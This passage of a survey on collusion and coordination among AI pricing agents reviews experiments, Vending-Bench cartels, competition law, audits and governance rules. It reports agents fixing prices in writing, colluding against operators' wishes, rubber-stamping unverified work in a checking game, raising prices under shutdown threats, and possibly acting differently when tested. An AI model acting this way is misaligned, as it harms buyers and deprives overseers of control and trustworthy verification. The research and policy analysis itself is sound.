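| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers' score was negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers stopped buying. The remaining buyers paid more than a monopolist would charge, while the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. An investigator who looked only at profits would mistake this for a competitive market.

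Much of the difference between the other models comes from their opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both models lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and changed them little after that, so markets that opened at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

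Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek seemed to raise profits above the average of the two models' single-model markets, but neither effect remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest exception was the market with one seller of each model, where prices were close to the competitive level.

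When sellers used different models or prompts, those that charged less profited more. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and had a profit gain of 0.87, while Gemini charged 1.85 and had a profit gain of 0.59. Fish and colleagues saw the same pattern when they paired agents given their two different prompts. The agent with the undercutting reminder charged less than its rival and earned more, though both charged more than the competitive price.

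*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) summarises work by Keppo and colleagues in which adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily. Collusion persisted when the models differed in size but not when a language model faced a Q-learner.

### Agents that can talk to each other

Agents can settle on a price much more easily when they can message each other. In Anthropic's pricing game from August 2026, between three and eight agents acted as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate. Agents with a private channel agreed on price floors by the third round.

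Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but competing sellers with identical costs would also be expected to charge identical prices. The markup over the wholesale price would help distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't report it or the number of runs. The written price floors are much better evidence of collusion.

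Letting sellers' agents communicate doesn't necessarily raise the sellers' profits. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five seller agents and five buyer agents trade metal in lots that each cost a seller $80 and were worth $100 to a buyer. When the sellers could message each other, the average price rose from $87.71 to $90.52, but their total profit fell from about $613 to $451, though profits varied too much between sessions to be sure of the fall. Dividing each profit by the average margin suggests roughly 43 sales with messages and 79 without, so the sellers seem to have held out for prices that buyers refused, losing a possible combined gain of $20 on each missed sale.

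The researchers treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two values. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand. The prices alone therefore can't show that the sellers colluded, and the case for collusion depends on their messages and written reasoning.

Pressure from a boss had a larger effect than messages did. When the company's chief executive threatened in a note to decommission agents that failed to keep healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. A warning alone that a monitor was reading the messages and that collusion would be penalized lowered the price to $86.24. With both the threat and the monitor, the price was $96.16, almost the same as with the threat alone.

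### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents have also formed cartels in a longer and less artificial test, Vending-Bench Arena, run by the company Andon Labs. In this simulation, each agent spends a year managing a vending machine at the same location as its rivals. The agents deal with suppliers and customers and can contact each other. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the simulation.

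These cartels are often short-lived. Reece (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a contest in which the agents all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* counts 11 truces that Claude Opus 5 broke, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Broken truces benefit buyers, but they don't mean that the agents had scruples about price-fixing. Opus 5 noted at one point that it might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

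According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents, meaning agents that try to exploit the model. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic had used this training for Claude Opus 4.7 and left it out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's explanation is plausible because an agent that has learned to treat business as a contest against untrustworthy opponents may use any means that works.

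Andon Labs, which ran the tests, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than its predecessors did. Anderson writes instead that the cartels and other misconduct disappeared at that point. The next model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing in AI safety tests* gives 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to cartels, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

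The training that Anthropic removed therefore probably made cartels more common, but it can't be their only cause. Removing it also had drawbacks. Opus 4.8 earned less in the simulation, and *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the model's safety report, notes some backsliding in adversarial situations and gives the missing training as the likely reason. A company that wants agents to be hard to cheat and unwilling to fix prices can't get both just by removing this kind of training.

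### What ends collusion once it has formed

Anderson reports that agents have also coordinated against the wishes of their operators, so operators as well as competition authorities need to know how to stop collusion. An operator could remove the reward for colluding, replace one of the agents, delete the agents' memories or fix whatever led them to collude. Cahyono compared these remedies in a game about checking work.

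In Cahyono's experiment, two agents each test a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. A rule forbids them to accept without seeing the other's complete log. But the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and each message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. The game rewards verdicts that match the true quality of the work, which usually favours accepting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. After a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive, based on 15 saved histories for each model.

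| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

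Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, but pairs that had started colluding usually continued after the reward stopped.

Replacing one agent worked only when the reward had also stopped, and only because the newcomer always rejected. The agent that stayed kept accepting unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different company.

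Collusion ended every time Cahyono wiped both memories completely. Deleting only the past conversations, only the private reflections or only the reasons given for past verdicts left some collusion in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part.

Repairing the cause worked best. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work to see whether they would check it. Agents that had colluded accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases. This remedy doesn't require anyone to catch the agents first, but an operator has to know the cause, which Cahyono already knew from having built it into the game.

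It isn't clear how far these results apply to price-fixing. In this game each verdict earns its points separately, so an agent gains by accepting whatever its partner does, whereas a seller gains from a high price only if its rivals charge one too. The behavior that persisted may be each agent's habit of ignoring an unworkable rule, and a price cartel might collapse sooner when one member leaves. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets, but neither was a usable test because even new agents didn't price competitively.

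### Do the agents collude or imitate textbook sellers?

An agent that charges a high price before seeing how its rivals behave can't be responding to them. The identical opening prices of Gemini and Claude suggest that these models already tend to price high, which they may have learned from descriptions of successful sellers in their training text. The models' notes also use textbook terms for collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, DeepSeek's notes mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds, and about half of Gemini's and Claude's contained some form of "cooperate" or "coordinate". But the notes may not give the models' real reasons, and a model that has read about tacit collusion could use these terms without following its logic.

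A better test, as with simpler pricing programs, is whether a firm could gain by replacing its agent while its rivals kept theirs. In the four-seller market, it often looks as though a firm could. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so only 18% of the time. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 while the others kept their prices unchanged would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. If retaliation is that rare, these high prices are closer to a mistake than to collusion, and the DeepSeek sellers were already profiting from that mistake. But most undercuts in the experiment were probably small, and a deep cut might provoke a stronger response.

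Fish and colleagues have better evidence that agents' strategies respond to each other. With the profitability prompt, an agent's price fell on average by about a tenth of its rival's latest price cut, and the effect lasted for several rounds. With the undercutting reminder, it fell by only about a fiftieth of the cut. The prompt that produced higher prices also produced stronger reactions, as the theory of collusion predicts. But the reactions were mild, and competitive sellers also lower their prices when a rival does.

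If the agents are mostly imitating, their prices may depend heavily on how a firm words its instructions, so laboratory results would be poor predictors of what any particular firm's agents will charge. The double-auction sellers charged most when they faced decommissioning. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's tests, quotes a Vending-Bench Arena prompt that also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, so some of the cartels there may be a response to that threat. A careful firm would leave out such threats, but it couldn't rely on the model's answers about how it would behave. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiments.

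The markets are also simple. They have at most eight sellers, buyers mostly follow a formula, and no new competitor enters, although unpredictable entry was the biggest obstacle to collusion among Q-learners. Fish and colleagues found that high prices persisted despite random changes in demand and differences in product quality, which makes this simplicity somewhat less of a concern. They also note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. The margins measured at German petrol stations came from older software, so they aren't evidence of how these newer tools affect prices.

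When agents agree on a price floor in writing, it matters much less whether they are imitating or reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been copying a cartel from its training text when it offered $2.15, but its rivals accepted the offer, which created an agreement between competing sellers.

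## Competition law and market rules against collusion by software

Two petrol stations that agree to charge €1.80 a litre break the law in most countries. They have usually done nothing illegal if each arrives at that price by watching the other, although drivers pay the same. Legislators and judges made this distinction with human managers in mind. Software that can arrive at the high price by itself has revived an old argument about where the law should draw the line.

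### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require at least two parties. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal per se, without requiring proof that it harmed buyers. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, a detailed inquiry into whether the agreement harmed competition. Firms can also knowingly behave alike because each observes the others and depends on what they do. The Ninth Circuit restated in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) that this doesn't violate Section 1 unless the firms have agreed to it.

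European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The EU's Court of Justice defined these in 1972 as coordination that knowingly substitutes practical cooperation for the risks of competition. The term is somewhat wider than "agreement", since it can cover one firm disclosing its pricing plans and another simply accepting the information. But some contact is necessary, and the Court has held since 1975 that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. The UK's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same words as the EU treaty.

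The American lawyer Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this position in 1962. He argued that any sensible seller considers how rivals will react, and that a court could not write a workable order against doing so. To stop North and South from colluding tacitly, a judge would have to tell North to ignore South's prices, which no competitive firm does, or set North's price. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose to collude tacitly, because one makes an offer by raising its price and its rival accepts by following. Courts have mostly sided with Turner.

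Software weakens Turner's second argument. A court can't order a manager to forget a rival's price, but it could order a firm to replace a pricing program, retrain it or remove one of its inputs. The gap in the law also mattered less when only people set prices, because they rarely sustained tacit collusion in groups larger than two.

### Messages, public prices and knowledge

The easiest case for the law is one like the truces in Vending-Bench Arena, where sellers' agents agreed on minimum prices. Such an agreement between human managers would be illegal per se, even if one of them later undercut the agreed price. In 1960 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a price list that didn't bind its members, because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point.

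It is hard to say whether firms have made an agreement when no person read the messages between their agents. Companies are generally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors treat pricing algorithms in much the same way. American courts would probably reason similarly in a civil case, though this seems untested for agents that nobody told to collude. Criminal convictions would be harder to get because they require intent.

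Competition law is simpler to apply when people agree first and then use software to carry out the deal. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a rival not to undercut it on Amazon. The two companies had set up repricing software to carry out the agreement, but using software was no defence.

Agents that only match each other's public prices are at the other extreme. American, EU and UK law all allow this in principle, even if the price reaches the monopoly level. The sellers' agents that matched each other to the penny on Anthropic's listings board would therefore probably not be breaking the law, unless they had used the board to send signals. A price that appears for a minute and attracts no customers could be a disguised invitation to collude, which the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue even if nobody accepts it.

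If a firm discovers that its agent has made a collusive deal in messages and keeps using the agent, that would be strong evidence that the firm approved. If the agent has only colluded tacitly, the firm's knowledge probably doesn't change its legal position. The firm could read in the agent's notes that a price cut would start a price war, look at its margins and leave the agent running, just as a manager may lawfully decide not to start a price war.

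EU law comes closest to penalising knowledge itself. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they had, for example, publicly objected or reported it. But the case still involved a message, and a firm that learns only what its own agent is doing has received nothing from a competitor.

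### When rivals buy the same pricing software

Shared software falls between these extremes. The hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn* all licensed GuestRev, a program that recommends room prices, for properties on the Las Vegas Strip. They adopted it one by one over about a decade, beginning with Caesars in 2004. Guests sued, alleging that the licences had raised room prices. They noted that the vendor advertised that 90% of its recommendations were accepted.

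The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the guests' claim. The guests had dropped their appeal on the allegation that the hotels agreed among themselves, and they didn't allege that the vendor used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. That left only each hotel's separate contract with the vendor, for advice the hotel could reject. The court compared the vendor to a market-research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. All of them may then sell late check-outs, but each still wants to win guests from the others.

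The comparison with advice about guests is weaker than it looks, because hotels that receive such advice can still compete over how to use it, whereas a price recommendation settles the price, which is what they compete on. The American Antitrust Institute, which urged the full court to rehear the case, argued that the ruling exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny despite expert consensus that it can raise prices and help firms collude. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026).

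The *Gibson* ruling is narrower than its result suggests, because the Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if a vendor shared confidential data among its customers. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to a third party. Two shops whose agents run on the same language model would probably be safe under the ruling as long as neither agent learns from the other shop's private data. A vendor whose agents shared one memory across competing customers would have much less protection.

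Pooled private data was central to the case against RealPage, the largest American provider of rent-setting software for apartment buildings. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes software that used competing landlords' leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts to recommend rents to each of them. The department alleged that landlords who licensed the software agreed with RealPage to share sensitive data and align their prices. It also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the software's model in ways that tended to raise rents.

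A guardrail in pricing software can keep rents higher by limiting cuts more tightly than increases. Suppose the software may raise a rent by up to 5% a month but cut it by at most 1%. If the model recommends a 5% rise and then a 5% cut, a $2,000 rent goes to $2,100 and then to $2,079. Without the limit on cuts, it would fall to $1,995.

The settlement restricts RealPage in several ways:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the owner's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
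- RealPage may train its models on other private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Its existing models may not distinguish places smaller than a state. Future models trained on private data may not distinguish places within the country at all.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation and must set their own rules for accepting one automatically. Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and cuts.
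- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department may extend.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid the department no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. In separate litigation brought by renters, a court in Tennessee has approved settlements totaling nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). In July 2026 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with another defendant, the landlord Willow Bridge. Some states are still pursuing RealPage. The judge in the District of Columbia case has cancelled the March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

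Because these defendants settled, no trial has tested the department's theory that licensing the same software can amount to an agreement to align prices. The settlement also doesn't restrict the use of public data. Lee Hepner, an antitrust lawyer quoted by Common Dreams, calls the settlement a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing." Under the proposed Willow Bridge judgment (Justice Department, 2026), information isn't private merely because a third party sells it by subscription. The agents in most pricing experiments would comply easily, since they need only their rivals' posted prices.

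### California and New York

Two state laws go further. The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, regulates any "common pricing algorithm". The term covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Alston & Bird (2025) point out that the data may be public, so two rivals that use the same language model to set prices might meet the definition.

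The act forbids only two things: using or distributing an algorithm that meets this definition as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal, and coercing someone to adopt its recommendation. An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, but legislators dropped this provision, which Morgan Lewis (2025) takes as a sign that they worried about discouraging innovation.

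The act's change to court procedure may matter more. In federal court, plaintiffs alleging a conspiracy generally have to plead facts that exclude the possibility of independent action, which is hard to do before they can see the defendants' documents or code. In California they now need only show that a conspiracy is plausible. This helps victims of a hidden agreement, but tacit collusion stays lawful because it involves no agreement.

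New York's law covers only residential rents but doesn't require a traditional conspiracy. Since 15 December 2025 it has targeted software with a "coordinating function", broadly meaning that it collects data from several landlords and recommends rents or occupancy levels to them. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) explains that both the software's operator and a landlord who follows its advice can be liable if they act knowingly or with reckless disregard. A landlord therefore has to understand what data the software uses. Tools that rely on one landlord's own data are generally safe.

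According to CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge*, the ban on pooling covers all types of data. RealPage has challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the state's attorney general has asked the court to dismiss the challenge. Even if the law survives, it wouldn't cover landlords who each used a separate agent and pooled no data.

### Liability for outcomes and audits of algorithms

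The most direct way to close this gap would be to make firms liable for high prices, however they arise. A regulator would estimate the competitive price and penalise firms that stayed well above it. This would catch agents that collude without communicating, but it would also make the regulator set prices in effect, and it would need to know each firm's costs to do so. The rule would also penalise firms whose prices are high because customers prefer them.

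The UK has a milder alternative, which lets its competition authority investigate a whole market and order changes without finding that anyone broke the law. In 2014 the authority's predecessor concluded that British cement producers were coordinating without needing an explicit agreement. It ordered one of them to sell a plant, restricted the publication of sales data and banned general letters announcing price rises. Because this kind of investigation doesn't require proof of guilt, it could deal with pricing agents today. But it is slow, and agents can change their prices thousands of times before it ends.

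Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should regulate the pricing program instead of the price, by banning algorithms with certain collusive properties, such as punishing a rival's price cut. Investigators would test for these properties by feeding prices into the program and recording its responses. This would turn Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut into a legal test. The test would miss the high prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found could arise without threats, and a language model might behave differently if it detected the test.

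*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that uses the seller's recorded data. For each price the seller charged, the auditor takes the days when the seller charged it and calculates how much more another price would have earned if rivals' prices had stayed the same. The difference is the seller's calibrated regret. A seller passes if its regret is close to zero.

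In the petrol game, suppose both stations charge the high price for 100 days. North earns 10 a day but would have earned 14 by charging the low price, so its regret is 4 a day and it fails the test. If both charge the low price, North earns 6 a day and would have earned only 2 by charging the high price, so it has no regret and passes.

The audit deliberately ignores retaliation, because the expectation of a price war is what sustains tacit collusion. North therefore can't defend its prices by arguing that a cut would have started one. A seller also fails if its software overlooked a profitable price cut, so the auditor doesn't have to determine whether high prices come from threats or poor learning.

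The audit also works on the earlier example in which one seller switches at random between €10 and €4 and its rival learns to charge just under €10. The rival passes because that is its best price. The random pricer fails because it averaged €2.20 per buyer and would have averaged €9.98 by undercutting its rival every day.

An auditor needs to know what the untried prices would have earned, so the software may have to experiment with prices or record more data. A more serious problem is that a seller can pass the audit by overstating its costs, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Suppose North earns a margin of 20 cents a litre on 5,000 litres at the high price, and would earn 12 cents a litre on about 11,700 litres if it alone cut its price. The cut would raise its profit from €1,000 to about €1,400. If North overstates its cost by 7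 cents a litre, the cut appears to lower its profit from €650 to €585, and the regret disappears. The auditor would have to check reported costs against what is reasonable in the industry, which is much easier for petrol than for software.

### Limits on data, speed and platforms

A limit on shared data, as in the RealPage settlement, is relatively easy to enforce because an inspector can check which data enter the software. However, it can't stop agents that collude by watching public prices. Hiding those prices would make it harder for sellers to punish each other for price cuts, but buyers need them to find the cheapest seller.

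Regulators could also limit how often prices change. In 2011 Austria restricted petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while allowing cuts at any time. Such a limit reduces the advantage of fast sellers over slower ones. It would do little against collusion between patient firms, because waiting a day to respond to a price cut hardly matters to them.

Online marketplaces can decide which seller buyers see first, a tool that governments lack. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show cheaper sellers to more buyers. In their simulations with Q-learners, a simple rule of this kind wasn't always enough, because the programs could take turns being the cheapest. Rules that also rewarded sellers for past price cuts stopped this rotation and lowered prices. However, a marketplace that takes a percentage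 of each sale may prefer high prices, so it may not adopt the rule that is best for buyers.

### Enforced rules in a simulated market

Operators can also write rules against collusion into the market itself. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works better than telling agents not to collude. It used the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where two firms set quantities of two products instead of prices. The firms could not exchange messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits. The study paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with itself and with the other two, and ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes.

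In the regime with no rule, agents were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second regime, they were also told in each prompt not to collude, divide the market or restrict output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms. Violations were not penalised.

The third regime added a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and suspended. A program called the Oracle checks the public market data for signs of collusion, such as firms changing output together or each concentrating on one product. A second program, the Controller, applies the penalty that the graph prescribes and records it in a log that nobody can edit. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for several rounds.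 Firms regain good standing through clean behaviour or when a sanction expires. Every round, each firm sees its own status and its rival's.

Under the design's deterrence condition, collusion doesn't pay when *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the petrol game, colluding earns a station an extra €400 a day. If the chance of a sanction is one in four each day, the sanction has to cost at least €1,600.

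Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They based the score on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, compared with the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
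| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The prohibition had mixed effects, reducing Grok's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 governed runs included at least one sanction.

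This is good evidence that agents respond more to penalties than to a prohibition alone, but weaker evidence that buyers benefit. The score measures specialisation and concentration, not prices. The Oracle penalises the same two things, and the notices told firms to diversify. In the original study, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities, the price formula gives 57.5, below the Nash equilibrium price of 63.3. A market can therefore score as severely divided even when buyers pay less than they would under competition.

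The profit figures raise the same doubt. At the Nash equilibrium, the two firms together would earn about 2,889 a round, so their profit with no rule is what they would earn in fewer than 28 rounds of competition. Some runs lasted at least 25 rounds. If runs usually lasted 25 rounds, the firms earned about a tenth more than competitors would, but if they lasted 50, as in the original study, the firms earned much less. A more convincing test would measure prices directly and use a market in which the agents clearly overcharge.

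Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and that their market has only two firms, which exchange no messages. An online marketplace would be a natural place to try such a graph, because its operator already sees every sale and can fine or suspend sellers. A regulator overseeing separate shops would first have to collect the data.

### The case against intervention

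Critics of intervention worry most about penalising firms that compete. As an invented example, suppose pricing agents collude in 50 of 1,000 markets, and an audit catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the competitive ones. It flags 45 colluding markets and 95 competitive ones, so about two thirds of the accusations are wrong. Any audit has this problem if collusion is rare. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid false alarms, but don't report how often the Oracle would fine firms that were competing.

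Restrictions can also make markets less efficient. Pricing software helps hotels fill rooms on quiet nights, and it didn't raise average margins at Swedish petrol stations. Limits on data may hurt small firms most because they have little of their own. The Justice Department partly accepted this argument. It allows the use of another owner's data for a property without two years of its own records, provided the property's owner has no comparable data and the other property is in a different metropolitan area.

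It is also unclear how common the problem is. Most evidence of collusion by independent agents comes from simplified simulations. The lawsuits mostly concern shared vendors, and the decisions have favored defendants, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*.

These objections are strong against heavy fines based on an audit alone, but much weaker against using an audit to decide where to investigate, because a wrongly flagged firm would then have to show its cost records rather than pay a fine. Several other measures don't require identifying a colluding market. Equal limits on rent increases and cuts cost honest landlords little, and a marketplace can favour cheaper sellers whether or not the others are colluding.

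The doubts about the prevalence of collusion are a reason to collect better evidence, but they don't show that it is rare. Researchers could detect the rise in margins at German petrol stations only because the stations have to report their prices, and few other industries publish such data. Court rulings are also a poor measure, because judges ask whether firms agreed, so lawsuits over tacit collusion between agents would fail however common it was. Regulators could learn more by requiring large sellers to keep their agents' prices, inputs and instructions, and by auditing a random sample before deciding on penalties.

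## Coordination failures and clashes between agents with incompatible instructions

Sellers' agents can act together to keep prices high, but agents often fail to coordinate even when it would help everyone involved. This can happen when agents share a goal, and also when their users have given them instructions that can't all be carried out.

### Why identical agents collide

A coordination problem is a game in which the players' interests largely agree but there is more than one Nash equilibrium, so each player's best action depends on which equilibrium it expects the others to aim for. Suppose two agents share a computer with two graphics chips, A and B, and each has to pick one without consulting the other. If they pick different chips, both finish their work and score 1, but if they pick the same chip, both crash and score 0.

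| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **First agent picks B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Either way of splitting the chips is an equilibrium, and neither agent prefers one to the other. But if the agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, the reasoning that leads one to A will probably lead the other there too. If each picks A with probability *p*, they pick different chips with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. At *p* = 0.9 it is 18%, and if the model always gives the same answer, it is zero. Trying again doesn't help if both copies conclude from the crash that they should switch to B. A cleverer model would toss a coin, which takes two attempts on average, but it can't do better unless something distinguishes the two agents.

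A convention can use such a difference. The philosopher David Lewis described a convention in 1969 as, roughly, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, when a different regularity would have served as well. Driving on the right is an example. For the chips, the convention could be that the agent whose name comes first alphabetically takes A. Both agents then have identical instructions but act differently. Neither gains by departing from the rule while the other follows it, so nobody has to enforce it.

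*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a larger version of this problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five first take the fork on their left, no forks remain and nobody can eat. The researchers counted a run as deadlocked if such a standstill ever occurred or if time ran out before every agent had eaten enough.

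When all five agents acted at once without messages, the deadlock rate ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, but they ate less than GPT-5.2's agents, so a lower deadlock rate doesn't always mean that a group gets more done.

| Change | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
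| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% | 0.56 |
| Agents told to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Agents told to vary their timing at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Seat number decides which fork an agent takes first | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages probably failed because all the agents announced their plans simultaneously and could not revise them. The seat-number rule worked best and required no messages. Each 0% result comes from 20 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 16%.

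Hasan and BusiReddyGari overstate their findings when they conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. Different models had very different deadlock rates under the same protocol, and the researchers tried the messages and rules only on Gemini. Still, for an operator whose agents share files or machines, adding a one-paragraph ordering rule is much cheaper than buying a better model.

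### Correlated choices

Copies of a model can make the same choice even when they have almost unlimited options. In Anthropic's experiment, 30 agents could give their branches any name, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". Two of the 30 agents picked at random would have the same branch name at least 35% of the time.

This result would have been impressive if the task had been to guess a partner's choice. Game theorists call an option that stands out to everyone a focal point, and copies of a model seem to share many of them. Similarity therefore helps agents that need to make the same choice, such as two agents that have lost contact and must look for each other's files, but hurts agents that need to make different choices.

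Similarity among agents can make their mistakes more harmful. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, calls this danger monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It also warns of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

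Suppose ten reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss it once in ten billion cases. If they are copies that make identical mistakes, all ten miss it 10% of the time, so the other nine reviews add nothing. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

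Agents that act alike can also exhaust a shared resource. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Anthropic doesn't give the system's capacity, so it is unclear how many more jobs the agents would have completed if they had sent fewer requests.

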